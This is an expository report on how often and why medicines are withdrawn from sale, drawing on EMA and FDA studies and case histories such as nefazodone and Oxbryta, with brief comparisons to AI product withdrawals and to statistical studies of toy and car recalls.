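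*Benefit-risk reassessment of medicines* (Bouvy, Huinink and De Bruin, 2016) includes drugs that stayed on sale after a review as well as those that were withdrawn. It covers all 73 formal reviews that the European Medicines Agency's expert committee completed from 2001 to 2012 because of doubts about a marketed drug's safety or effectiveness. In the 61 reviews of a single active ingredient, the committee left the licence unchanged in only two and kept the drug on sale under new conditions in 39. These conditions ranged from an extra line on the label to a narrower group of patients. Ten reviews ended in suspension, and in the remaining ten the licence was revoked or the maker gave the drug up before a decision. After allowing for suspensions that the committee later lifted and for reviews of whole drug classes, about a quarter of the 73 led to removal (the paper gives both 19 and 20 as the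 total).

The danger itself often did not decide the outcome. Of the seven single-drug reviews that the researchers classed as concerning the liver, six ended with the drug still on sale. A drug's age also made little difference once a review had begun. Of the 17 drugs that had been on sale for five years or less, 6 (35 per cent) were suspended by the committee or left the market, compared with 13 of the 42 older drugs with known launch dates (31 per cent).

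Two of the drugs, efalizumab and natalizumab, could cause the same rare and often fatal brain infection. Efalizumab treated psoriasis, a skin disease. Regulators suspended it in 2009 after three confirmed infections in patients who had taken it for more than three years, and its maker gave it up because it did not intend to run the trials needed to restore the licence. Natalizumab treats multiple sclerosis. In 2010 the committee reviewed a risk of about 1 in 1,000 after two years of use and kept the drug on sale with changed conditions. Only natalizumab stayed on sale, probably because the two drugs treated different diseases and their patients had different alternatives. Bouvy and colleagues did not test what separated the two groups of drugs, but they too suspect that effectiveness and the number of other treatments mattered.

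The latest American list, in Bindel and Seifert's *US postmarketed drug removals* (2026), counts 166 drugs that have left the United States market since 1955, for any reason. The groups with the most removals included anti-inflammatory painkillers in the same broad family as rofecoxib, with 13, and fluoroquinolone antibiotics, with 10. Cancer drugs were much less prominent than one might expect, given that they are often highly toxic. Bindel and Seifert argue that a rare but serious harm can be reason enough to replace a drug when patients have many alternatives, while doctors and regulators accept greater risks in life-threatening disease. Heavy use of common drugs also gives rare harms more chances to appear.

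A decision to keep a drug on sale can be provisional. The European committee reviewed sibutramine, a slimming drug, in 2002 after two deaths from heart problems, and left it on sale during a trial to investigate the risk. Patients in the trial had more heart problems on sibutramine than on placebo, and the committee suspended the drug in 2010. A study that ended in 2005 would have recorded it as having passed its safety review.

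### The share of approved drugs that regulators or makers withdraw

To measure how common withdrawal is, researchers have to follow every drug from approval onward, including those that cause no trouble. Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, did this for new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. They searched 26 annual editions of the standard American compendium of drug labels to find when each drug first acquired a boxed warning, the most prominent kind the FDA requires. Lasser later worked on an extended study of approvals up to 2009, and The Hospitalist reported its counts.

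Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 newer drugs for a median of 11.7 years, according to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. The drugs included 39 biologics, which are medicines made from living cells or organisms. Lane, Lynn and Shakir (2018), in *Investigation assessing the publicly available evidence supporting postmarketing withdrawals, revocations and suspensions*, summarise an older British cohort alongside their own European data.

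| Drugs followed | Number | Withdrawn for safety | New boxed warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1972–1994 | 583 | 22 (3.8%) | Not applicable |
| United States, approved 1975–1999 | 548 | 16 (2.9%) | 45 drugs |
| United States, approved 1975–2009 | 748 | 32 (4.3%) | 114 drugs |
| United States, approved 2001–2010 | 222 | 3 (1.4%) | 61 warnings |

Withdrawal is rare in all four cohorts. Lasser and colleagues counted 65 warnings and 16 withdrawals, a ratio of about four to one. Downing's group counted 61 boxed warnings and three withdrawals, about twenty to one, plus 59 FDA safety announcements. Part of the difference could be chance. If the withdrawal rate were always 2.9 per cent, a group of 222 drugs would have three or fewer withdrawals about one time in nine.

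These raw percentages understate the long-run risk, because some drugs had been on sale for only a few years when the counting stopped. Lasser and colleagues corrected for this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates the risk one period at a time. Suppose researchers follow 100 drugs and 4 receive a warning within five years, so 96 per cent get through that period without one. Of those 96 drugs, 50 have been on sale for only five years, so they drop out of the calculation. The other 46 have been on sale for ten years, and 4 of them receive a warning in the second five years, so 91.3 per cent get through. Multiplying 0.96 by 0.913 gives 0.877, a ten-year risk of about 12 per cent. Dividing the eight warnings by 100 drugs would have given 8 per cent.

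Correcting for incomplete follow-up raised the estimated chance of withdrawal over 25 years from 2.9 to 4 per cent, and the chance of either a withdrawal or a new boxed warning from 10 to 20 per cent. The second figure rose more because warnings tend to come late, so incomplete follow-up misses more of them. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of launch, while half of all withdrawals and warnings came within seven. In Downing's cohort, the median time to the first safety event was 4.2 years, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017).

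Lasser and colleagues concluded that doctors should avoid new drugs when older ones work about as well. The FDA replied that the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002). In the extended study, the rate of new boxed warnings or withdrawals was 26.7 per 100 drugs approved after a 1992 law designed to speed up approvals, against 21.2 per 100 before it, according to *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014). The timing suggests the law may have contributed to the increase, but other things changed in those decades too, including how readily the FDA issued warnings.

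A count of withdrawals is a poor guide to how safe drugs are. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* argues for counting boxed warnings instead, since withdrawals are rare and depend on more than a drug's dangers. Warnings are more numerous, which makes comparisons steadier, but a rise in warnings can reflect either more dangerous drugs or more careful regulators, and neither count measures injuries.

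### Why recent withdrawals look faster

Both Oxford reviews found that newer drugs left the market sooner after launch. The way the lists were built would produce some of that pattern even if nothing had changed. The 2016 list ends with withdrawals in 2013, so a drug launched in 2003 could appear on it only if it left the market within ten years, while a drug launched in 1960 had 53 years. Because of this effect, which statisticians call right truncation, the list leaves out withdrawals that had not happened by 2013, and it leaves out more of them for recent launches.

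To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose that five of the drugs launched each year are eventually withdrawn, one each after 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 years.

| Launch year | Longest time the list can record | Withdrawals on the list, in years after launch | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 53 years | 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 | 10 years |
| 1990 | 23 years | 2, 5, 10, 20 | 7.5 years |
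| 2003 | 10 years | 2, 5, 10 | 5 years |
| 2008 | 5 years | 2, 5 | 3.5 years |

The median falls by almost two-thirds even though the speed of withdrawal stays the same. Neither Oxford paper lists this among its limitations. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute the shorter intervals mainly to better detection of adverse reactions. That may be partly right, but their data cannot separate better detection from truncation.

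Truncation also makes the interval from first report to withdrawal look shorter for newer drugs, so it is worrying that they found no consistent improvement in it. Regulators may be responding to known dangers as slowly as before, or more slowly. The 2016 paper gives a more hopeful figure. From 1985 onwards, more than 80 per cent of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, against just over half across the whole list. If that figure groups drugs by launch year, as the paper's charts do, truncation inflates it.

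In lists compiled by date of withdrawal, old drugs can lengthen the median time on sale. McNaughton, Huet and Shakir (2014), in *An investigation into drug products withdrawn from the EU market*, studied the 19 drugs that left the market throughout the European Union between 2002 and 2011. The median time on sale was 23 years, far longer than in the approval cohorts. Any drug still on sale in 2002 could enter the list, and several dated from around 1960. The British cohort had a median time to withdrawal of four years, but it followed drugs launched from 1972 to 1994, so it could not record a forty-year delay.

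Of the 19 drugs, nine had been on sale for 11 years or less, nine for 28 years or more, and only one, a sleeping pill with three ingredients, for the median of 23 years. The list combines new drugs whose dangers emerged quickly with old ones that regulators had licensed under weaker rules, or whose risks they later judged less acceptable. Bouvy and colleagues found the same split and suggested both explanations.

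Lane and colleagues found that drugs had been on sale for a median of 36.5 years before 18 withdrawals, revocations or suspensions between July 2012 and the end of 2016. The longest period was 84 years, for methadone, a treatment for opioid dependence. Regulators acted against versions containing a particular additive, but the researchers counted from the first approval of the active ingredient, as they did wherever they could. A figure counted this way reflects the age of the substance more than how long it took to notice a danger.

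Lane and colleagues also found that reviews took a median of 204.5 days (about seven months) from formal start to decision, with a range of 93 to 756 days. In the Oxford list, the median time from first report to withdrawal was three years for drugs launched after 1960. The lists cover different drugs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the delay comes before a formal review begins.

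The European studies also help explain the fall in reliance on case reports. McNaughton and colleagues found that case reports contributed to 18 of their 19 withdrawals. The Oxford figure for the newest drugs is lower, at 35 per cent, because the Oxford researchers recorded only the strongest type of evidence for each withdrawal, while McNaughton and colleagues recorded every type. Randomised trials contributed to 12 of the 19, and to 13 of Lane's 18. Both European studies, however, included research published up to a year after the withdrawal, so some of it may have appeared too late to influence the decision. Regulators still seem to rely on case reports to alert them to problems, but they now usually have other evidence by the time they act.

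### Differences between countries

The Oxford intervals end at the first withdrawal, but patients in other countries often keep taking the drug after that, as they did with troglitazone. Only 43 of the 462 products (9 per cent) were withdrawn from every market where they were sold, and 179 (39 per cent) were withdrawn in only one country. At least 16 drugs linked to deaths stayed on sale in some countries after two or more other countries had withdrawn them. The painkiller metamizole, for example, can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. Doctors reported the first death in 1952, Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974, Sweden later let it back for a time, and India acted only around 2013.

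Even regulators with access to the same evidence disagree. McNaughton and colleagues found 12 more drugs that had left some European Union countries but not all. Spain, Finland, Belgium and Ireland withdrew the painkiller nimesulide, which is more toxic to the liver than comparable drugs, while 15 other member states still sold it. The European committee reviewed it in 2003, 2007 and 2011 and each time kept it on sale with changed conditions. Bindel and Seifert found that 25 of the drugs that had left the American market and not returned were still approved in at least one European country. They class 15 of those as FDA bans, but that label is unreliable, since they apply it to rofecoxib, which Merck withdrew itself. In a statement accompanying the 2002 study, Lasser's co-author Sidney Wolfe named three drugs still sold in the United States after other countries had withdrawn them, including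 trovafloxacin, an antibiotic linked to nine deaths or liver transplants.

Africa had the fewest withdrawals relative to its number of countries, with 63 products across 54 countries, compared with 309 across 50 in Europe. Onakpoya and colleagues interpret this as a sign that harmful drugs stay on sale longer in Africa, and they cite a World Health Organization finding that 39 per cent of African nations lack adequate capacity to regulate medicines. The comparison assumes that a drug withdrawn in one country should have been withdrawn across the continent. But the researchers did not know which countries had licensed each drug, and a country cannot withdraw a drug that was never sold there. Their finding that African countries usually took longer to act after a first report is better evidence of weak regulation. Poorer countries may also keep a risky drug because it is cheaper than the alternatives.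 *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* examined drugs that some countries have withdrawn and others officially list as essential.

### Applying the drug records to AI

A list of withdrawn AI products would have the same faults as the Oxford lists, but worse. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so a list of withdrawn chatbots of its generation that closed at the end of 2026 could include no delay longer than about four years. A median delay of three months on such a list would not show that AI companies act faster than drug companies. A fairer comparison would use the share of products withdrawn within a fixed period, such as the first year after launch, counting only products launched at least that long before the list closed.

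Calculating a withdrawal rate requires a count of released products. The FDA has a record of how many drugs it approved in 1995, but most AI products need no approval, and nobody keeps a complete register of launches. For most kinds of AI product, there is therefore no rate to compare with the four per cent of drugs withdrawn in the American cohorts. That four per cent would also be a poor forecast for AI products, because the drugs in those cohorts had already passed trials and a regulator's review.

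Milder corrections to AI products would be even harder to count than withdrawals. Lasser and colleagues could find boxed warnings because publishers printed them in a yearly book. An AI provider can tighten a filter without telling anyone, leaving only screenshots and user complaints as evidence of the old behaviour. A researcher who counted only public withdrawals would miss most corrections, and might wrongly rate a company that quietly repairs its products the same as one that ignores complaints.

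The long delays over fatal overdoses have a close parallel in AI, where companies often attribute harm to misuse. Since 2012, European drug law has counted harm from misuse, overdose and medication errors as adverse reactions. Four of the five actions in Lane's study that cited deaths involved misuse, overdose or medication errors. An AI incident record that left out misuse would exclude cases such as a user coaxing a chatbot into giving self-harm instructions, even where a safer design could have prevented the injury.

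## Stated and documented reasons for drug withdrawals

Any list of drugs withdrawn for safety depends on records of why each drug left the market. The 2016 Oxford list leaves out drugs that makers dropped for purely commercial reasons, so it could miss a dangerous drug if the maker blamed poor sales and nobody contradicted the claim.

Official records often omit the reason for a withdrawal. Hall (1999), in *Pharmaceutical product discontinuations unrelated to safety*, noted that American companies had to tell the FDA within 15 working days of discontinuing a product, but did not have to say why. Hall, who worked for the drug company AstraZeneca, argued that companies discontinue drugs for many reasons besides safety, but conceded that nobody had enough information to say how common each reason was.

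Someone who doubts a company's explanation can check it against the regulator's published findings or trial results. Lawsuits sometimes reveal internal documents, as they did with Merck's own count of deaths among patients on rofecoxib. The FDA also has a formal procedure for ruling on whether a drug was withdrawn from the US market for reasons of safety or effectiveness.

### Why the FDA has to rule

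The ruling on why a brand-name drug was withdrawn decides whether other companies may sell generics, which are cheaper copies of it. Since 1984, a company that copies a drug has not had to repeat the original trials. It shows that its version has the same active ingredient, strength and form and reaches the bloodstream in the same way, and otherwise relies on the original's approval. If the maker withdrew the original because it was hurting people, that approval is no longer a sound basis for selling the copies. But blocking copies of a drug that was withdrawn for poor sales would deprive patients of them for no good reason.

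*How Often Does FDA Withdraw Drugs Using Discontinuation Petitions?* (Gaffney, 2015) describes another purpose of the ruling. Without it, a company could launch a patented new version of its drug, stop selling the old one, and leave competitors with nothing to copy.

*Determination of reasons for voluntary withdrawal of a listed drug*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the FDA to decide whether a drug was withdrawn for safety or effectiveness reasons before it approves a copy of that drug. The FDA must also decide this if it has already approved copies, or if anyone petitions it to. Petitioners must submit all the evidence they have about the reason. If the FDA finds a safety or effectiveness reason, it removes the drug from its public list of approved products, approves no more copies and starts proceedings to suspend the existing ones. Otherwise, it moves the drug to a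 "discontinued" section of the list and the copies stay on sale.

The often-quoted 5 per cent figure comes from Karst (2015), *How Often Are Drugs Withdrawn For Safety or Effectiveness Reasons*. Karst, a lawyer who writes about the FDA, searched the Federal Register back to 1994 and found 215 rulings on why a drug was withdrawn. Only 11 of them, or 5.1 per cent, gave safety or effectiveness as the reason. Gaffney splits the count by decade and finds that 2 of 66 rulings gave those reasons from 1996 to 2005, and 9 of 149 from 2006 to 2015.

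Danger may explain more withdrawals than the one in twenty implied by the figure. Karst noticed that the allergy drug terfenadine was missing from the 11 because the FDA had handled it in another type of notice, which withdraws approval. The FDA had issued about 250 of these since 1994 for human and animal drugs together, many for routine reasons such as a company's failure to do something the FDA required. After allowing for them, Karst guessed that the FDA had withdrawn around 600 applications in all for safety or effectiveness reasons. That overstates the number of drugs, since every generic copy has its own application. One intravenous dose of ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, accounted for five applications.

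The rulings are also a skewed sample. Many exist because a company wants to sell a copy, and few companies want to copy a drug known to be dangerous. The FDA still issues the rulings, and a single notice can cover more than one drug, as in 2025, when one cleared a whole list of products.

A ruling that a drug was withdrawn for safety reasons can benefit its maker. In April 2013 the FDA ruled that the original OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, had left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons. Its maker had by then replaced it with tablets that are harder to crush and abuse. The ruling kept cheap copies of the old tablets away from people who might misuse them, and it also protected the new tablets from competition with those copies. Gaffney reports that several companies have retired older drugs this way.

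### How many withdrawals are for safety

Counting drugs rather than rulings gives a much larger share of withdrawals for safety. The FDA approved 740 new drugs from 1980 to 2009. By December 2010, 118 of them had left the market, 26 (22 per cent) mainly for safety, so safety withdrawals removed 3.5 per cent of the 740. The FDA's own table gives the same rate, with 11 safety withdrawals by the end of 2007 among 314 new drugs whose applications it had received from 1993 to 2004. The two groups overlap, so the second count is only a partial check on the first.

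The oncologist Vinay Prasad cited the figure of 26 explicit safety withdrawals out of 118 in a 2014 article, and Gaffney (2014), in *Is a Drug Unsafe or Just Unprofitable?*, inferred that the other 78 per cent were withdrawn for commercial reasons. The comparable British share, for 1972 to 1994, was 59 per cent. But the 78 per cent includes every withdrawal not explicitly for safety, so it combines drugs that demonstrably failed to sell with drugs whose makers gave no reason, or gave one that nobody checked. The 22 per cent attributed to safety is therefore better read as a minimum.

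### Nefazodone

The stated reasons for withdrawing nefazodone, an antidepressant that Bristol-Myers Squibb sold as Serzone, differed by country. The drug went on the American market in 1994. Public Citizen's *Petition to Ban Antidepressant Nefazadone (Serzone)* counted 53 reports of liver injury in the FDA's database up to early 2002, including 11 deaths, and the FDA required a boxed warning in January 2002.

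Sweden's regulator wanted to go further and require doctors to monitor patients' livers. According to Public Citizen, the company took the drug off the Swedish market on 1 January 2003 rather than accept this, and left the rest of Europe the same month, while other countries were considering similar rules. Onakpoya and colleagues (2015) instead report that European regulators withdrew the drug for liver damage and that the manufacturer claimed commercial reasons. Health Canada (2003) partly supports both accounts, reporting that the company removed the drug in Europe while Spain and Turkey suspended sales.

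| Place | What the regulator wanted | End of sales | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Liver monitoring in Sweden, with other countries considering it; suspension in Spain | January 2003 | Commercial |
| Canada | An end to sales because of liver damage | November 2003 | Adverse events, including liver failure |
| United States | A boxed warning, with sales continuing | June 2004 | Commercial: falling sales and generic competition |

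The European explanation, "commercial reasons," may have been true in a narrow sense. An antidepressant that needs regular blood tests is hard to sell against a dozen that do not, so a safety rule can make a profitable drug unprofitable. But someone who read only that explanation would not learn about the drug's risk to the liver.

The American explanation is harder to defend. CBS News' *Anti-Depressant Taken Off Market* reported that the company denied adverse events had played any role in the US withdrawal, although it had acknowledged them as the reason in Canada. Hundreds of patients were suing it at the time. Wolfe (2004), in *Serzone Withdrawal Insufficient; Complete Ban Needed*, called the business reason "questionable" because retail sales had topped US$100 million in 2003. But one year's figure doesn't show whether sales were falling, and generic versions were already taking part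 of the market.

The FDA agreed with the company that Serzone had not been withdrawn for safety reasons. It refused Public Citizen's petition for a ban on 14 June 2004, the day sales of the brand ended, and had the label changed to steer doctors towards other antidepressants first. In October it formalised its position in *Determination That SERZONE (Nefazodone Hydrochloride) Was Not Withdrawn From Sale* (2004), so the generic copies stayed on sale. Thomas Laughren, an FDA official, had earlier explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Ban Antidepressant, Watchdog Group Says* that liver failure was rare and that keeping the drug might save lives among patients whom no other antidepressant had helped.

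The FDA's ruling on Serzone is a judgement about the drug, which is what generic makers need. The agency based it on medical literature and reports of side effects, and nothing in its notice suggests that it examined how Bristol-Myers Squibb decided to withdraw the drug. A company that abandoned an acceptable drug for fear of lawsuits would get the same ruling as one whose sales had collapsed. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of motive, although Pink Sheet's *Nefazodone Generics Stay On Market Following FDA Analysis Of Serzone Withdrawal* observed that it might help Bristol-Myers Squibb in the coming liability cases.

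*Per-Drug Case Files*, the supplement to a recent study of withdrawn drugs, treats nefazodone as a borderline case and excludes it from the main group of 29.

### Tositumomab

The dispute over nefazodone was about what the company knew and would admit, but possibly nobody, including GlaxoSmithKline, knows why the company withdrew tositumomab. It sold tositumomab as Bexxar for non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and stopped in February 2014 "for marketing reasons".

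According to Gaffney's summary of the article, Prasad used tositumomab to question what such a phrase means. The FDA approved the drug in 2003 based on a study of 40 patients that had no comparison group and measured whether tumours shrank. The company then had to run a trial for the FDA comparing the drug with rituximab, the standard treatment, but too few patients enrolled and it never finished. A similar trial that ended in 2011 found no advantage over rituximab. The drug could cause severe allergic reactions and long-lasting falls in blood cell counts, and 10 per cent of patients in the approval trials developed another cancer. Prasad suggested that safety worries may have contributed to the drug's declining use.

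Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many of the cancers in the 10 per cent figure the drug caused. There is also a competing explanation for the poor sales. Xconomy's *Why Good Drugs Sometimes Fail* (2013) presented tositumomab as an excellent drug that doctors had financial reasons to avoid. Cancer specialists could earn money by giving rituximab in their own infusion centres, but tositumomab is radioactive, so prescribing it meant sending patients elsewhere and losing that income.

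Both explanations could be right. Separating them would take evidence of why individual doctors chose as they did, which sales figures don't provide. The trial GlaxoSmithKline never finished would at least have shown whether patients lost anything when their doctors avoided the drug. Without that trial, "marketing reasons" is not a false explanation, but it is not very informative.

### Rofecoxib and Oxbryta

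A company can also acknowledge that it withdrew a drug for safety reasons but omit the most serious harms. Onakpoya and colleagues point out that when Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, its statement referred to unpublished trial data and did not mention deaths. The omission may be innocent, since the statement was about the trial that prompted the withdrawal, but Merck had known since 2001 of excess deaths in two other trials. Patients who read the statement would have underestimated the drug's danger.

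Pfizer's withdrawal of Oxbryta allows a closer comparison because regulators published their own accounts. Oxbryta treats sickle cell disease, in which misshapen red blood cells can block small vessels and cause attacks of severe pain. The FDA approved the drug in 2019 through a faster route that accepts early signs of benefit and normally requires further trials after launch.

On 25 September 2024 Pfizer (2024) announced that it was withdrawing Oxbryta worldwide because the drug's benefit no longer outweighed its risk. The company said the data suggested "an imbalance in vaso-occlusive crises [pain attacks] and fatal events" that needed further assessment, but it gave no numbers and did not say which group of patients had more of these events. The next day the FDA (2024) reported that in trials after approval, patients on Oxbryta had more pain attacks and more deaths than patients on placebo.

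The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2025) reported that in a trial of children at higher risk of stroke, eight died on Oxbryta and two on placebo. In a trial of patients with leg ulcers, one patient on Oxbryta and none on placebo died in the first 12 weeks. Eight more died in the next 12 weeks, when all patients were taking Oxbryta.

These counts are alarming but small. If the two groups of children were the same size and the drug made no difference, ten deaths would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11 per cent of the time. There was no placebo group to compare with the eight later deaths in the ulcer trial. Pfizer's request for "further assessment" was therefore scientifically reasonable, even if its wording gave patients very little information.

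The larger gap in Pfizer's statement is that it said the company had notified regulators but did not mention that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was already reviewing the drug. The agency had opened its review on 29 July 2024, two months before the announcement, because of the deaths in the children's trial. In September, new data from two patient registries, which follow people in ordinary care, suggested that patients had more pain attacks on Oxbryta than before they started it, and the EMA suspended the drug while it examined this. The final registry analysis did not confirm the increase, but the agency kept the suspension because of the trial results. EMA's *Oxbryta* records the European Commission's binding decision of 9 December 2025.

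Pfizer and the regulators agreed on the reason for the withdrawal but differed on how much to disclose and whether to present the decision as Pfizer's alone.

### What companies say when a drug is withdrawn

Critics may have picked individual cases like these because they are bad ones. Lexchin (2021), a Canadian doctor and professor of health policy, tried to be systematic by searching newspapers and press releases for company statements about 31 drugs that had left the Canadian market since 1990 because they were dangerous or did not work. Two people independently sorted the usable statements, which covered 22 of the drugs, into four groups.

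| Company's position | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with the withdrawal | 10 |
| The drug could stay on sale with restrictions | 2 |
| The company might bring the drug back | 3 |
| Agreed with the withdrawal | 7 |

In 15 of 22 cases, the company disputed or qualified the decision to withdraw its drug. Companies did not seem more willing to agree when the evidence was stronger, but only three withdrawals rested on systematic reviews, which is too few to draw a conclusion. According to *Companies’ statements about drugs withdrawn from the Canadian market*, Lexchin's slides on the same study, companies agreed with one of those three withdrawals and with six of the 15 that rested on case reports or similar evidence.

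Lexchin also found that companies objected to 9 of 14 withdrawals up to 2009 but agreed with 5 of the 8 since, according to The Conversation's *Drug companies protest when Health Canada withdraws their products for safety reasons*. In the slides, this shift is only "possibly" a trend.

Lexchin's study measures something narrower than honesty, since a company can openly report a regulator's safety finding and disagree with it. Novartis did this with the painkiller lumiracoxib, telling Canadians that it did not accept the assessment of the data. Half of the statements concerned withdrawals in other countries because Lexchin could find no Canadian quotation. The study also covers only drugs that officials had already linked to harm or failure, so it cannot detect a dangerous drug withdrawn quietly for stated commercial reasons, which is the case that matters most here. Lexchin disclosed having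 been paid for a brief in a lawsuit over a drug's side effects.

The study shows that companies have strong reasons to resist the word "unsafe". Lexchin lists fear of legal liability, concern for the company's image, and hope of getting the drug back on the market. The hope is realistic, since two of the 22 drugs returned to the Canadian market. Lexchin also allows for honest disagreement about the evidence, or about whether the benefits were worth the risk.

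Companies and regulators can also negotiate the public wording. *Drug Products That Have Been Withdrawn from the U.S. Market* (2012), a table of company and FDA statements, says that makers typically withdraw drugs "in close consultation with FDA". Lexchin says much the same of Health Canada, and worries that a company's private objections may shape what the regulator does. The only evidence Lexchin offers is an American case, in which Janssen pressed the FDA for a weaker amputation warning on a diabetes drug.

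### Reasons that mix

Hall argues for taking companies at their word, first because most withdrawals have ordinary causes. After a merger, a company may own two drugs for the same purpose and withdraw one. Better treatments replace older ones, as happened with the mercury-based drugs once used for high blood pressure. When governments phased out the gases that propelled older asthma inhalers, small makers could decide that a new design would cost more than it earned. New Zealand's limits on drug spending contributed to the loss of two antiviral drugs.

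Hall also describes Debendox, a morning sickness drug whose maker withdrew it in 1983 rather than keep fighting American lawsuits that blamed it for birth defects. There was no conclusive evidence that it caused any. The lawsuits were a real commercial reason for the withdrawal, but the safety reason was only an allegation, so treating the litigation as proof of danger would misclassify the case.

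Drug withdrawals often have no single reason. One Health Trust (2014) describes a study of 61 new antibiotics that the FDA approved from 1980 to 2009, of which 26 later left the market. Six were formal safety withdrawals and 19 had failed commercially or clinically, but doubts about safety had helped limit the success of some of those. The original paper, *Approval and Withdrawal of New Antibiotics and Other Antiinfectives in the U.S* (2013), found that new antibiotics left the market at more than three times the rate of other drugs. When doctors have several antibiotics to choose from, even a mild worry about one can lead them to pick another, and its maker can then truthfully cite falling sales.

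Most drug withdrawals are probably made for commercial reasons, but the drugs involved were not necessarily all harmless. Nobody has published a figure for how many commercial withdrawals began with a safety problem, and one could not be reliably calculated from the available records.

### Reasons for AI withdrawals

The FDA has to determine why a drug left the market because other companies want to rely on the original drug's approval. No agency does this for AI products, because nothing in law depends on the reason. A company can build a rival to a discontinued chatbot without relying on an earlier approval, so no official has cause to find out whether the first chatbot was hurting people, and the rival may unknowingly repeat the fault. By contrast, the makers of generic nefazodone had to include the stronger warning.

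Mixed reasons are likely to be common in AI withdrawals too. A chatbot feature that upsets its users will probably lose them, and the company can then withdraw it for low use, as GlaxoSmithKline did with tositumomab. AI companies have evidence that drug companies lack, because their logs record when people stopped using a product and sometimes what they complained about first. Outsiders rarely see those logs unless a court or regulator demands them, but they can compare what a company says in different countries, which is how the contradiction over nefazodone came to light.

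## Statistical studies of toy and car recalls

Drug records rarely show how a company weighed the decision to withdraw. Toy and car recalls are another source of evidence, because American companies have publicly announced thousands of them, either jointly with a regulator or on its orders. Most studies of these recalls use regression, which estimates how an outcome, such as the time before a recall, varies with one factor while the other measured factors stay the same. Regression can reveal a pattern across hundreds of firms, but researchers can only infer the motive behind it.

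### What delays a toy recall

Hora, Bapuji and Roth (2011), in *Safety hazard and time to recall*, studied 528 toy recalls that 216 firms made in the United States between 1993 and 2008. They measured the time from the day a toy first went on sale to the day of the recall announcement. *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*, in strategy+business, gives the main results.

| Comparison | Share of recalls | Difference in time to recall |
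|---|---|---|
| Nobody had reported an injury or damage ("preventive"), against recalls that followed one ("reactive") | 62% preventive | Preventive recalls took about 750 days, 150 longer than reactive ones |
| Flaw in the design, against a fault in manufacturing | 76% design | Design recalls took about 130 days longer |
| Toy company announced the recall, against a retailer or distributor | More than half by toy companies | Toy companies took much longer |

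Companies that acted before anyone was hurt therefore took longer to act than companies that waited for an injury. Hora and colleagues suspect that firms "might be delaying recalls in a bid to protect their market value", since investors often treat a preventive recall as an admission of guilt. The gap could also arise without deliberate delay, because a recall counts as preventive if it comes before any injury, whether or not the firm inspects its products carefully. A toy that chokes children soon causes injuries, which lead to a quick reactive recall. A toy with too much lead in its paint can sit in homes for years before anyone tests it, and its recall then counts as preventive but slow. Unless a regression accounts for such differences between hazards, they will inflate the 150-day figure.

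The design result can also be explained in two ways. Manufacturing faults may be easier to trace, because faulty paint from one supplier often affects several toy companies at once. The other explanation is that a company that recalls a badly designed toy has to blame itself, and may have to show competitors how the toy works.

Hora and Bapuji later worked with Etayankara Muralidharan of MacEwan University in Canada on a larger study, of 833 recalls by 445 firms from 1988 to 2018. MacEwan University (2021) reports that firms took longer to recall toys with severe hazards if they had made recalls before, if the defect lay in the design, or if the toy was expensive. Muralidharan, in *Parents should do research on toy recalls before buying Christmas gifts*, suggests that firms facing a severe design defect want to finish investigating and settle who is accountable before they speak publicly.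 When a factory is at fault, they can move faster because consumers already tend to blame overseas manufacturers. Neither source gives the length of these delays.

The finding on past recalls surprised the researchers, because in the car industry experienced firms recall severe defects faster. Experience could teach a firm how to run a recall or how much one costs, and the toy makers seem to have learned the latter. The two toy studies are not fully independent, because they share two authors and the later study covers every year in the earlier one.

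### Who starts a car recall

American carmakers can recall a model on their own initiative or under pressure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, compared the two kinds of recall at the six largest manufacturers from 1980 to 1998. The government tended to start recalls that were larger, involved less hazardous defects, and affected older models or financially weak firms. Manufacturers were more likely to start inexpensive recalls.

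The paper's supplement reports a probit, a regression for outcomes with two possible values, on 479 recalls. Rupp and Taylor's coefficients allow a rough estimate of how much each factor matters. For a type of recall that the government starts half the time, a highly hazardous defect would cut the government's share to between 33 and 38 per cent, depending on the version of the analysis. If the model were at least three years old, the share would rise to nearly 90 per cent. A high credit rating, a sign of financial strength, would lower the share to 33 per cent in one version and 42 per cent in the other, but neither drop is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

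It may look as if the regulator left the dangerous cars alone and chased the trivial cases. Rupp and Taylor offer a more charitable explanation in a model of the decision. A maker recalls a car when the repairs would cost less than the injury claims they prevent. Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 cars, 1 in 1,000 will fail, and each failure will cost it US$50,000 in compensation, or US$5 million in all. If 60 per cent of owners bring their cars in and each repair costs US$80, the recall costs US$4.8 million and the maker goes ahead. (The model assumes that owners who ignore the notice lose their claim, though in practice it only weakens their case.)

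If the maker has a 10 per cent chance of going bankrupt before the claims arrive, the compensation it expects to pay falls to US$4.5 million, and a recall no longer saves it money. The regulator can investigate only some models, so it should leave the most dangerous ones to makers that will act anyway and spend its budget on those that makers would ignore. On this account, public enforcement matters most for financially weak firms, costly repairs and moderate hazards.

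### Recalls announced close together

Carmakers also appear to time their recalls in response to one another's. *Hiding in the Herd* analysed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years, an average of one every five or six days. Many recalls would fall close together by chance at that rate, so the study used a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. It found that 73 per cent of recalls came in clusters. A cluster typically began after 16 days without a recall announcement, lasted 34 days, and included 7.6 recalls after the first.

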